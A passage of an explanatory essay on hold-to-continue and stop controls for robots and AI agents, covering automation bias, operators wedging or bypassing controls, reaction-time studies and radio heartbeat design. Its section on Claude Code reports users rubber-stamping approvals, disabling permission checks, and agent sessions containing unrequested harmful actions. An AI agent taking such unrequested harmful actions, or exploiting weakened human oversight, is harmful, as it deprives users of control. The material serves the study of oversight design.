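Cummings and Mitchell then ran their own test with 12 people who had experience of drones, the military or flying. After about 90 minutes of training, each person supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. In one version, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself when the rules of engagement allowed it, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so the operator could refuse. People using this version showed signs of *automation bias*, a tendency to go along with what a computer proposes. The other versions offered timetables or advice and left the operator to arm and fire, so none of them tested consent alone.

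Thirty seconds is a long warning for a robot arm. If people with that much time still let the computer go ahead, a stop button with no waiting period is very unlikely to work better for the same kind of decision.

Operators who must consent to an action can also approve it without noticing that it is wrong. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. In each descent, an air traffic control instruction led to a conflict, either because it contained goals that couldn't both be met or because the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots had to agree before the automation acted, but they often failed to notice the conflict and approved the action anyway, especially when time was short.

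Pilots were worst at noticing conflicts when the instruction was fine but the automation's way of carrying it out was not. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that pilots were most likely to miss these conflicts when the automation did more than they expected. For example, a pilot who asks for a lower altitude checks that the altitude is right but may not look for an accompanying change of speed.

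This suggests that an enabling device may work poorly for supervising an AI agent. The 757 pilots could at least see a proposal on a display. The woman in the shower sees none, and the arm can easily do more than she expects, so her switch gives her very little protection against a planner's mistake she can't foresee.

### Approving the work of software agents

The largest body of evidence on approval now comes from programmers. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, asked for the user's approval before each action by default, which made it a clear case of management by consent. Users could also let it act without asking and interrupt it when they wished.

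Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approve all the agent's actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Over the same period, they go from interrupting the agent in about 5 per cent of turns to about 9 per cent. The company concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but step in when something needs correcting instead of checking each step.

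That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions follows from the change of mode, because somebody who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt. People also gave mostly mundane reasons for interrupting, and few resembled an emergency stop. In 32 per cent of cases they were supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

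Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company stopped making step-by-step approval the default. Users had been approving 97 per cent of requests. Most requests are harmless, so that rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and inserted one plainly dangerous command into each tester's session. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. An AI classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

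| What Anthropic measured | Early | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything in advance | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |
| Dangerous commands that testers refused | about 17% | about 5% |

In the last row, "later" means after 50 or more requests in one session. This looks very much like Mackworth's decrement, but it appears in people who had to answer every request, so being forced to act didn't keep them attentive.

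The testers may have been more careless than real users, because they weren't working on their own code and nothing they approved could damage anything they cared about. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But its figures from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check.

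People rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans the agent showed them, but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Many of those rejections were probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that someone read the plan. A robot could show the woman in the shower a simple picture of what it's about to do, back first and then shoulders, and ask for her approval once.

Much of the rest doesn't carry over to robots. Anthropic judged only 0.8 per cent of its agents' actions to be irreversible, and nearly half of all the actions were software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a user who returns after ten minutes can still read what happened and undo it. Moving from approving actions to interrupting them makes sense for a programmer because interrupting late does little harm. That often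 isn't true of a robot within reach of a person, since nobody can undo an injury such as a broken wrist.

### Wedges, gum and saved permissions

Some operators defeat the control on purpose. In the cab of the crashed Waterfall train, the NSW Ministry of Transport found marks under the desk that matched the handle of a signal flag. The handle, wedged between the desk and the pedal, kept the pedal in its middle position with nobody's foot on it. The investigators checked a random sample of 29 other cars of the same type and found similar marks in every one. In eight of them, someone had applied a gum-like substance, apparently to stop the handle from slipping.

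There were also accounts of drivers using elastic bands and bags to hold the twist grip. The investigators thought that drivers had made most of the marks, but some could have come from maintenance workers, who may have used a flag to hold the pedal. The investigators had no evidence that the dead driver had wedged his pedal that day, and his weight was enough to explain why it stayed down.

In 2006 HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that workers had bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. The figure covers guards and door switches as well as held controls, so it isn't a rate for enabling devices. Workers usually bypassed the devices to finish sooner, or because they had to set up a machine or clear a fault and couldn't see what they were doing with the guard closed. A worker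 who has to bypass a safeguard to do an ordinary job will probably leave it bypassed.

Programmers do much the same with permission requests. According to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of those rules allowed either any command or a programming language that can run any command. Sixty-two per cent of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again". Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that tiredness with the requests had been pushing its engineers to bypass them.

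Drivers of partly automated cars defeat the control more subtly, by satisfying the reminder and going back to what they were doing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by car insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. The car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and became more insistent if they didn't respond. Over the month, the number of reminders that reached the more insistent stage fell by almost two thirds. But the drivers had also learnt to fit other activities in between the reminders, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean they had become more attentive.

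The drivers were giving the signal that the car required, without using tape or a wedge. A regular reminder tests whether someone can respond to reminders, which people can do with enough practice while paying attention to almost nothing else. Operators of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine similarly grew used to dismissing its error messages.

### What designers can do

*Anti-tie-down logic* keeps a machine from starting until the operator has released the control. A factory press with two buttons, for instance, typically requires the operator to press both within half a second of each other and to release both before the next stroke. If one is taped down, the press stays still. ABB's older robot applied the same principle by requiring a release before a restart.

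This catches someone who tapes the switch before starting work, but not a driver who holds the pedal normally, pulls out of the station and then uses the flag to hold it down. To catch that driver, the system must require releases along the way, as Sifa does, or record how the control behaves. A human hand shifts and trembles slightly, so a switch that measured force instead of just open or closed could distinguish a weak hand from something unnaturally steady, such as a firm rubber band.

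Varying the prompts helps keep operators from answering by rhythm. Sifa86 varied the timing, but the content can also vary, so that the same answer is not always correct. Airport X-ray machines do this by inserting pictures of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage. A robot supervisor could occasionally see a fake fault on the screen, and the robot would slow down if she missed it. Anthropic's planted commands were a one-off experiment of this kind. Planting them routinely would give the employer a running estimate of how often supervisors miss real faults, and supervisors would see apparent dangers more often.

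A camera can check whether someone's eyes are open and pointing the right way without the operator having to do anything. It would detect a sleeping driver, and it's harder to fool than a steering-wheel sensor that can be defeated with a weight. But it can't detect whether someone looking at the arm has noticed that it's moving wrongly. In the shower, a camera would also intrude on the person's privacy, and steam would often block its view.

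The remaining option is to require the held switch only while the arm is touching the woman or moving near her head, so that she can rest her hand while it rinses the sponge. If the arm is in contact for four minutes of a ten-minute wash, she holds the switch for less than half the time and gets several breaks. This reduces both hand fatigue and the temptation to defeat the switch. However, the arm must then detect when it is near her, which requires a safety-rated sensor.

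Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code lets routine commands through and stops risky ones. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. That seems right for robots too, provided there are few enough reviews for somebody to pay attention to each.

### Which failure is easier to see

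Hold-to-continue controls usually give more warning of failure than press-to-stop controls. A switch that is too stiff causes nuisance stops and complaints before it causes injuries. A wedge used to hold the switch down leaves marks, and a controller can record that a button stayed pressed for six hours without any movement. A stop button looks the same whether or not a supervisor is ready to press it. After Waterfall, investigators could measure the pedal and test it with volunteers, but they couldn't establish whether the guard had been awake. His solicitors thought he had probably fallen asleep for a moment, but he denied it.

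Planted faults would narrow this gap by testing whether the supervisor notices a problem and presses stop. Without them, only an emergency shows whether people will use a press-to-stop control. Inspecting the button at Davis station would not have revealed that riders would fail to press it.

The advantage is of little use if nobody looks. Anyone who bent down could have seen the marks under the desks, and the instructor's memo was more than 14 years old when the train crashed. Meanwhile, the NSW Ministry of Transport found that related safeguards, including the medical checks on drivers, were based on the assumption that the pedal would always stop the train if a driver collapsed.

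## Reaction time and network delay

Even an operator who is awake, watching and willing to act needs time to react, and the machine keeps moving until it is stopped. Releasing a held switch should be quicker than pressing a button because the hand is already in place. In experiments, this saved 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, or 3 to 8 cm of travel at the usual top speed for manual work. With either control, noticing the danger and deciding what to do often takes longer than the time saved. On a radio link, the two controls differ most when messages are lost.

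### From the first wrong movement to a standstill

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided a technician's response into perceiving the movement, deciding whether to stop it, and moving a hand to the button. Etherton (1987), in *Systems Considerations on Robot End Effector Speed as a Risk Factor*, added the time that the robot's controller and brakes take. A remote control also needs time to transmit the signal, so the total is:

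**T = T_perceive + T_decide + T_move + T_transmit + T_brake**

An arm at distance d approaching at speed v arrives after d/v seconds. If a technician's face is 300 mm from an arm approaching at 250 mm per second, she has 1.2 seconds for all five steps.

| Step | Letting go of a held switch | Pressing a stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive | See or feel the arm go wrong | The same |
| Decide | Sometimes skipped, if fright opens or clenches the hand | Always needed |
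| Move | Open the fingers | Reach for the button and press it |
| Transmit | Almost instant by wire, slower by radio | The same |
| Brake | Depends on the arm, its load and its speed | The same |

For the reach, Helander and colleagues proposed Fitts's law, a standard formula for how long people take to move a hand to a target:

**T_move = I · log₂(D/S + 0.5)**

D is the distance to the button, S is the button's size, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. Reaching a button 2.5 cm wide takes between 150 and 260 milliseconds if it is 10 cm from the hand, and between 320 and 550 milliseconds if it is 60 cm away. Someone letting go of a switch has no target to reach, so this step takes only as long as opening the fingers.

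A robot arm can take longer to brake than the operator takes to reach the stop button. According to Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, the stopping time depends on the arm's speed, its load and how far it is stretched out. For stops triggered by an open safeguard, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* adds 500 milliseconds to allow for a single fault. An arm that kept moving at 250 mm per second for that extra half second would travel another 12.5 cm, whichever control the operator had used.

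### Timing people beside robots

Helander and colleagues took their slowest figures from a Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues (1984). Participants pressed a button on a teach pendant to make a robot rise, but it moved towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, and two standard deviations above that average was 1.42 seconds.

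Two accounts of this experiment conflict on how the participants stopped the robot. Helander and colleagues wrote that participants pushed a stop button, but Helander and Karwan (1987), in *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, wrote that participants released the button they were already holding. The second account is more detailed, and it fits the set-up better because the participants had a finger on a motion button when the robot went wrong.

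If it is right, participants took 0.53 seconds to let go of a hold-to-continue control. In that case, they must have spent most of that time noticing that the robot was going the wrong way and deciding what to do. They were probably also less frightened than someone who lets go by reflex.

The standard deviation of the reaction times works out at about 0.45 seconds, nearly as large as the average. Reaction times can't be negative, so some responses must have been very slow. If the distribution were bell-shaped, about 2 per cent of reactions would take longer than 1.42 seconds. Without knowing its shape, one can only say that the share is at most 20 per cent.

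Helander and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment. Nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move to a target and back. They had to hit a palm-sized button if the arm went past the target. Each trial had 20 to 30 movements, of which three overran. The men had practised on two overruns beforehand.

| Arm speed | Approximate reaction time | Average overrun |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 cm/s | 400 ms | 6 cm |
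| 25 cm/s | 310 ms | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 250 ms | 10.9 cm |

The men reacted faster to a faster arm, but not by enough to keep the overrun from growing. The overrun increased linearly with speed, as it would if the men noticed the mistake once the arm was about 3.5 cm past the target and then took another 0.16 seconds to hit the button. A faster arm covers the 3.5 cm sooner but travels further in the next 0.16 seconds. Cutting the speed by two thirds therefore reduced the overrun by only 45 per cent.

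In two other experiments, people did not react faster to a faster arm. *Safe Speed Limit of Robot Arm During Teaching and Maintenance Work* (1993), a Korean study, found that reaction time rose slightly with speed. Fukaya (1993), in *Evaluation of Danger Perception Ability by Tactile Sense of the Aged*, found that speed had no effect on reaction time between 16 and 163 mm per second. Fukaya's participants had a hand on a motionless arm and felt it start, so they didn't have to judge by eye whether it had gone too far. If reaction time doesn't depend on speed, slowing the arm helps more than the pilot experiment suggests.

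### How much time the reach takes

Collins isolated the time it takes to reach for an emergency stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 stood behind a plywood barrier, each holding down a touch pad on a pendant with three fingers while a robot repeated a task. When the arm moved erratically, they let go of the pad and pressed the emergency stop on the same pendant. Collins tried ten positions for the button and two sizes, half an inch and one inch across, and timed each man 60 times.

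Timing started when the man let go of the pad, so it covered only the extra time that someone whose hand is already on a held control needs to press a stop button. Averages ranged from 0.110 seconds for a large button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 seconds for a small one on its left side. Buttons on the front were quickest because the hand could move straight to them.

The larger button saved 2 to 17 milliseconds. Fitts's law, with the constants that Helander and colleagues suggested, predicts roughly 60 to 110 milliseconds for a reach of a few inches. The formula is therefore a poor guide to button size on a pendant, at least for men who had practised 20 stops and knew roughly where to reach.

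In a preliminary test by Fukaya, people with a hand already on the stop button pressed it 390 milliseconds after the robot started to move. With the hand away from the button, they took 718 milliseconds. The difference of 328 milliseconds is about twice the time of Collins's longest reach. The difference was similar, at 314 milliseconds, when people were reading a book and had waited two or three minutes for the robot to move. They then took 608 milliseconds with a hand on the button and 922 without.

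The table converts these times into distances at 250 mm per second, leaving out braking.

| What takes the time | Seconds | Distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reach to a button on the pendant (Collins) | 0.110 to 0.169 | 28 to 42 mm |
| Extra time with the hand away from the button (Fukaya) | 0.328 | 82 mm |
| Average reaction (Sugimoto and colleagues) | 0.53 | 133 mm |
| Slow reaction (Sugimoto and colleagues) | 1.42 | 355 mm |

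Shortening the arm's travel by four centimetres can keep a gripper from reaching a technician's hand, but it doesn't protect somebody who reacts slowly. Even if the 1.42 seconds included a reach, subtracting Collins's longest reach would still leave the arm more than 31 cm of travel. A held switch saves more time when the stop button is on a wall, or when a frightened person's hand moves before they have decided to move it. None of these experiments measured how much time that reflex saves.

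Fukaya also tried to make pressing the button as automatic as letting go, by mounting it on the robot's arm. Participants kept a hand on the button so that if the arm lurched forward, it would push the button against the hand. They responded a little faster, but they pressed the button themselves after feeling the arm move. Keeping a hand in the right place also tired them.

### Feeling the arm move

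The woman in the shower has an advantage over a technician because the robot arm is touching her. In his main experiment, Fukaya compared nine people aged 64 to 75 with four aged 22 to 24. They held the stop button in one hand, so they didn't have to reach for it, and either watched the robot or rested their other hand on it. Sometimes they also had to read out numbers from a screen.

| Average response while reading numbers aloud | Older group | Younger group |
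|---|---:|---:|
| Watching the robot | 377 ms | 310 ms |
| Touching the robot | 296 ms | 225 ms |

Fukaya explained that people can easily ignore a movement at the edge of their vision, whereas an arm that starts to move drags the person's hand with it. But his robot stood still until it went wrong. An arm scrubbing someone's back is always moving, so the person may not feel the difference between a normal stroke and the start of a bad one.

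The participants reacted more slowly when they had to add one to each digit before reading it out. Even with a hand on the robot, the older group took 440 milliseconds and the younger group 292. Fukaya added three standard deviations to allow for slow responses, which gave 863 milliseconds for the older group. An arm moving at 250 mm per second travels 22 cm in that time. Reaction times also varied more among the older people, and three of the nine were about as quick as the students. But Fukaya doubted that employers could solve the problem by testing older workers and choosing only the fast ones, because even fast workers may become less attentive when nothing dangerous happens for a while.

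### What small groups of men can't show

Collins tested twelve men in their twenties, and Helander and colleagues tested nine men. The Japanese experiment of 1984 was a little more mixed, with seven male students, three women and one person described only as "aged". These groups are large enough to show that a reach takes time and that the position of the button matters, but a safety limit depends on how slow the slowest operators are, and the groups are too small to show that.

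If one operator in ten reacted dangerously slowly, a random group of nine people would have a 39 per cent chance of including no slow operators, and a group of twelve would have a 28 per cent chance. Collins timed each of twelve men 60 times, and this repetition makes the average for those men more precise but gives no information about anyone else. An all-male group also can't show whether women, who on average have smaller hands, would take longer to reach the same button.

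The participants were also ready for a fault because they had practised, knew that the robot would soon malfunction, and in most cases had little else to do. Real operators may wait months for a fault and may miss it altogether. *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) tested nine participants, four of them industrial workers, under harder conditions. The robot arm travelled further before they stopped it when they had a demanding task, when the light was as dim as 10 lux, and when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Laboratory times are therefore best treated as the fastest to expect in a workplace.

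### Why 250 mm per second?

The usual speed limit for manual work has been 250 mm per second since the 1980s. It was originally meant to give people time to react. An early edition of ISO 10218, as quoted in ABB's *IRB 6400R*, defined reduced speed as one that gives people enough time to leave the hazardous area or stop the robot.

Helander and colleagues called the figure "clearly arbitrary". Helander and Karwan wrote that members of the American committee on robot controls, and of the group advising the United States on the ISO standard, had also recognised this. Other bodies had suggested lower limits. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, proposed 6 inches (about 150 mm) per second, and Japan's industrial safety association recommended 140 mm per second.

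The Japanese figure was the only one that Helander and colleagues could trace to an experiment. A technician teaching a robot might have her face 20 to 30 cm from the arm. At 140 mm per second, the arm travels just under 20 cm during the slow reaction time of 1.42 seconds, so it stops short of her if the brakes act almost immediately. At 250 mm per second, it would travel 35.5 cm and hit her.

In later work, Beauchamp used the same viewing distance and recommended a speed limit of 170 mm per second for robots without a dead-man switch. The Korean experiment supported a higher limit of about 250 mm per second.

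The current edition of ISO 10218 keeps this limit and tightens how robots must comply with it. According to IBF Solutions, Part 2 makes reduced speed a mandatory safety function and caps it at 250 mm per second. Citing the draft of Part 1, KEBA says that robots in Class II, the stronger class, must monitor this speed with a safety-rated function.

Official guidance now treats 250 mm per second as an upper limit that may still be too fast. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for American workplace inspectors, says that the robot must be slow enough for a person to avoid hazardous contact, and never faster than 250 mm per second. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from Germany's accident insurers, justifies the limit on the grounds that a robot moving at that speed generally poses only a risk of bumping someone, and says that the speed should be lower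 where the arm could crush a person.

The German reason is easier to defend than the original one. By the force calculation for collaborative robots, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg may hit a hand that is free to move at about 1,400 mm/s, but may move at only 160 mm/s if the hand is against a wall. A limit of 250 mm/s is therefore slow enough if the arm bumps a free hand, but too fast if it clamps the hand against something. This reasoning doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts, but it does depend on what the robot is carrying, since a bump from a welding torch is worse than one from a smooth casing. DGUV also notes that the limit applies at the robot's tool holder, so the tip of a long tool can move faster when the wrist turns.

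None of this gives a technician a reliable chance of stopping the arm before it touches her. When her safety depends on stopping it in time, the reaction-time evidence supports running the arm at a lower speed, and she also needs the hold-to-continue switch.

### When the signal goes by radio

Suppose a carer supervises the shower from the next room, with a camera and a wireless control. She sees each movement late because the picture takes time to arrive, and her response takes time to get back. If the two delays add up to 100 milliseconds, an arm moving at 250 mm per second travels another 2.5 cm, and a car at 50 km/h another 1.4 metres. The delay is the same for both controls as long as the link works.

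The two controls behave very differently when the link fails. A simple stop button transmits only when somebody presses it. If one message in a hundred is lost at random, the transmitter can send the stop command five times, and it is very unlikely that all five copies will be lost. But repeating the command doesn't help if the battery is flat or the carer has walked out of range. No copy arrives, and the arm keeps moving as if she had never pressed the button.

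While the operator holds the switch, the transmitter keeps reporting that it is closed. If she lets go, the next message reports that the switch is open, and the robot arm stops. The arm also stops if the transmitter's battery dies, because the messages end.

The part that counts the messages has to be at the robot's end, because a controller at the carer's end can't stop the robot once the link is down. In *The Construction of Man-Machine Interface for Remote Control Robot*, Sugimoto and Ikeda (1988) assumed that operators would inevitably give wrong commands, and likewise put the main interlock on the robot's side.

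### How many missed messages should stop the robot?

A robot that stopped at the first missing message would stop far too often. With a heartbeat of 20 messages a second and a 1 per cent loss, it would stop about every five seconds. Designers therefore wait for several misses in a row. If each message has the same chance p of getting lost, regardless of what happened to the others, the average number of messages before r consecutive losses is:

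**N = (1/pʳ − 1) / (1 − p)**

For p = 0.01 and r = 3, N is about 1.01 million messages. At 20 messages a second, that takes 50,500 seconds, or 14 hours.

| Misses before stopping | Wait after the last message | Distance at 250 mm/s | Average time between nuisance stops |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 150 ms | 38 mm | 14 hours |
| 4 | 200 ms | 50 mm | 58 days |
| 5 | 250 ms | 63 mm | 16 years |

Each additional miss allowed before the robot stops adds 50 milliseconds of delay and makes nuisance stops about a hundred times rarer. Moving from three misses to five therefore seems worth the extra 100 milliseconds, or 2.5 cm of travel. It seems even more worthwhile for a company with a hundred robots, which at three misses would have a nuisance stop somewhere every eight and a half minutes.

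The calculation fails because real message losses come in bursts. For example, a metal trolley rolls between the transmitter and the robot, another device starts using the same channel, or a vehicle's connection passes from one phone mast to the next. Each of these events can cause several messages in a row to be lost.

Even mild clustering of losses makes nuisance stops far more frequent than estimated. Suppose the link still loses 1 per cent of its messages overall, but each loss has a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. A burst of losses then begins about once in 200 messages. A quarter of bursts last for three messages or more, so a robot that stops after three misses has a nuisance stop every 40 seconds. One burst in sixteen lasts for five or more, so a robot that waits for five misses has a nuisance stop every 2 minutes and 40 seconds instead of every 16 years.

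Sending messages more often doesn't solve this. At 100 messages a second, the formula predicts a nuisance stop about every three years, but five messages sent within 50 milliseconds are likely to meet the same interference. An installer learns more by recording the gaps between messages at the site for a few weeks, with people and equipment moving as usual. If the link regularly drops out for half a second, the installer has to accept 12.5 cm of unsupervised travel at 250 mm per second, slow the robot down, or use a better link. A second radio on a different frequency helps if the same obstacle doesn't block both.

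Counting missed messages also doesn't detect delay. If a network delays every message by two seconds, the messages still arrive at regular intervals and the robot counts no misses, but it is acting on a switch position that is two seconds old. The robot can guard against this by sending out a changing number and accepting only messages that return a recent one.

### Surgery and driving at a distance

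Recent telesurgery shows how short the delay can be on a good link. In January 2025, SS Innovations, an Indian maker of surgical robots, reported a delay of 35 to 40 milliseconds during a heart operation on a patient 286 km from the surgeon. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, a randomised trial in China published in the *BMJ* in 2026, involved 72 patients having prostate or kidney operations. In the remote group, surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 km from their patients, and the average round-trip network delay ranged from about 20 to 48 milliseconds.

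These delays are shorter than Collins's quickest reach. Distance isn't the main cause of delay within a country, since the Indian link was no faster than some of the much longer Chinese ones. Distance matters more for satellites, because a signal sent through a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 km up, needs almost half a second for the round trip even if the equipment adds no delay.

However, average delay is a poor measure of interruptions. A surgeon can adapt to a steady delay of 48 milliseconds, but a connection with the same average might freeze for a second at a bad moment. Trials with a few dozen operations on carefully prepared networks can't show how often that would happen in routine use.

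UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering equipment in cars, already deals with lost connections. It lets a driver stand outside a car and park it with a remote control from up to 6 metres away. The control is hold-to-continue, so the driver has to keep operating it while the car moves. If the driver lets go, moves out of range or loses the signal, the car must stop immediately. This suits a car that is parking slowly near its driver.

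Germany has allowed remote driving on the road from a control centre since December 2025, under an ordinance with a five-year trial period. If the connection fails, the vehicle must bring itself into a state of minimal risk. Braking hard in a fast lane may not achieve that, so the vehicle must do more than detect the lost connection and brake.

### A stop button needs a heartbeat

A wired emergency stop detects a broken connection through its closed loop, so DGUV points out that unplugging a teach pendant halts the whole system. This is inconvenient in factories where technicians carry one pendant from robot to robot, so some of these factories install a circuit that bypasses the loop while a technician changes the plug. DGUV recommends a timer on the bypass, because the bypass button could stick or someone could deliberately jam it.

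A radio stop button without a heartbeat has no such loop, so it can fail unnoticed. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to be available at all times, and a button that may have lost its connection an hour ago can't meet that requirement. The transmitter therefore has to keep sending messages that the button is not pressed, and the robot has to stop when they stop arriving. The messages should also come from the circuit that reads the button. If a tablet's network software sends them, they may continue after the program that reads the button has crashed.

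If a press-to-stop control sends a heartbeat, a regular signal whose loss stops the robot, it handles a dead battery or a lost connection as well as a held switch does. It also causes the same nuisance stops when the link is poor. A carer in the next room still has her hands free, but the heartbeat, like the current in a wired loop, continues whether or not she is awake.

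## When stopping is itself dangerous

Held switches stop machines more often than stop buttons do, because hands tire and slip. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor usually waits until someone squeezes the switch again. But a two-legged robot can fall over, a machine lifting a patient can leave them hanging in the air, and a driverless car can block an ambulance. With machines like these, a needless stop can hurt somebody, so the case for hold-to-continue depends on what the machine does after the signal ends.

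### Robots that fall when the power goes

An industrial arm has brakes that hold it up without power, but a two-legged robot stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, by the technology chief of the safety company FORT Robotics, explains that if a category 0 stop cuts the power at once while a humanoid is walking, the robot can no longer catch itself or lower itself under control. Its fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. FORT has a commercial interest in gentler stops, but the physics behind this explanation is not in dispute.

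The article's example is a robot weighing 150 pounds, or 68 kg. If its centre of mass is a metre above the floor, it falls with about 670 joules of energy. An arm with an effective mass of 10 kg, moving at the manual limit of 250 mm per second, carries about 0.3 joules. Even if the humanoid is standing still when it loses power, it can topple onto anyone within about its own height.

The American company Agility Robotics makes a two-legged warehouse robot called Digit. The company's *Built for the Real World* recounts that early versions had only a remote emergency stop. Its engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot. Stopping on a lost signal is right for most robot arms, but it made Digit fall over whenever the robot lost contact with this controller.

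Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over. The company didn't consider this enough to protect people nearby, so its deployed Digits worked behind barriers. A controlled stop also needs working motors and a charged battery, so it can't help if either fails.

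### A robot that kneels

Agility Robotics announced its next model on 15 September 2026 in *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026). The company uses "cooperatively safe" to mean sharing a space with people, at a safe distance, without barriers. According to the announcement, as quoted by Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, when Digit 5 detects a person it may avoid them, stop, or take up "a seated position". In a promotional video, the robot drops to its knees when somebody comes round a corner.

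Kneeling makes a fall less likely and less harmful. If it halves the height of the centre of mass, it halves the energy of a fall. A robot that rests stably on its knees may also be able to stay there with the power off, which a standing robot can't do.

Kneeling takes time, though. If Digit needs 0.1 seconds to respond and one second to kneel (both invented values), somebody walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.76 m in that time, compared with 0.64 m for an arm that responds and brakes in 0.4 seconds. Digit therefore has to detect people from further away than an arm does, which is difficult at a blind corner. If it might fall while kneeling, the safe distance also has to include its height.

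Digit 5 kneels when its sensors detect someone, but a designer could also have it kneel when an operator releases a held switch. It is hard to judge from a video how well either would work near people, because a video can show the robot kneeling but not how often its sensors miss someone. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids are still less predictable than similar wheeled robots, and riskier to be near.

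### The standard for robots that balance

Existing robot standards leave a gap here. When ISO proposed a new one, ISO 25785-1, it explained that ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of a robot moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and that the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

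By June 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, at which national experts comment before any public vote. In March 2026 DIN opened a project, *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, to adopt the text as a European and German standard. Agility is helping to write the text, which gives the committee experience of real falls and the company some influence over the rules for its own product.

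The draft covers only workplaces that keep the public out, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls, such as a humanoid that someone steers continuously. It would apparently still cover a humanoid that plans its own route but needs someone to hold a switch to permit movement. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which lag behind the technology.

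### Freeze, go limp or cut the power

An arm that doesn't have to balance can still do harm by stopping while it is pressing on someone. Suppose the arm in the shower is pushing on the woman's back with a force of 105 newtons, and her chest is against the wall, when her hand opens. ISO/TS 15066 gives the back a stiffness of 35 newtons per millimetre, so the arm has pushed her flesh in by 3 mm. If it stops there, it keeps pressing with 105 newtons. Backing away by 3 mm would in theory end the pressure, but the arm would have to move further because the rest of her body also compresses a little.

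| What the arm does | If it has pinned her | If she is leaning on it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds position with its motors | She stays pinned, but the arm can back away on command | It keeps holding her up | Power and a working controller |
| Loses power and locks its brakes | She stays pinned until someone releases the brakes | It keeps holding her up | Sound brakes |
| Goes limp | She can push it away, but it may drop onto her | She falls | Nothing, unless motors carry the arm's weight |
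| Backs away | She is free | She falls | Power and a clear path |

Cutting the power makes a robot arm go limp only if it has no brakes; an arm with brakes locks. A better way to let a person push the arm aside is to keep the motors on and have them support the arm's weight. The controller then needs an accurate figure for any load the arm is carrying. If it compensates for a 3 kg load that isn't there, the arm pushes upwards with about 30 newtons.

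The University of Bonn's telepresence robot used several of these responses. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that weighs about 140 kg and has two arms on a wheeled base. An operator in another room controls it through a headset and motorised supports strapped to their arms and hands. The supports push on the operator and the robot can touch people, so either could hurt someone. The team therefore gave both the robot and the operator's controls two emergency stops, one in software and one in hardware.

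On the operator's side, the software stop makes the arm motors hold their position, and the support crew can then move the arms by pressing buttons on them. The hardware stop cuts the arms' power, and brakes lock every joint. On the robot's side, a wireless button triggers the software stop. The robot's arms and head hold still, while its base loses power so that a person can push the robot away. The hardware button on the robot cuts battery power and shuts down everything, including the sensors and the main computer.

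If the robot has pinned someone, the software stop is usually better, because a helper can still move the arms or roll the base back. The hardware stop is for cases where the software can't be trusted, and it locks the robot's arms and leaves rescuers with no working controls. The crew therefore need to know which button does what, but a bystander should be able to press a button without thinking about its effects.

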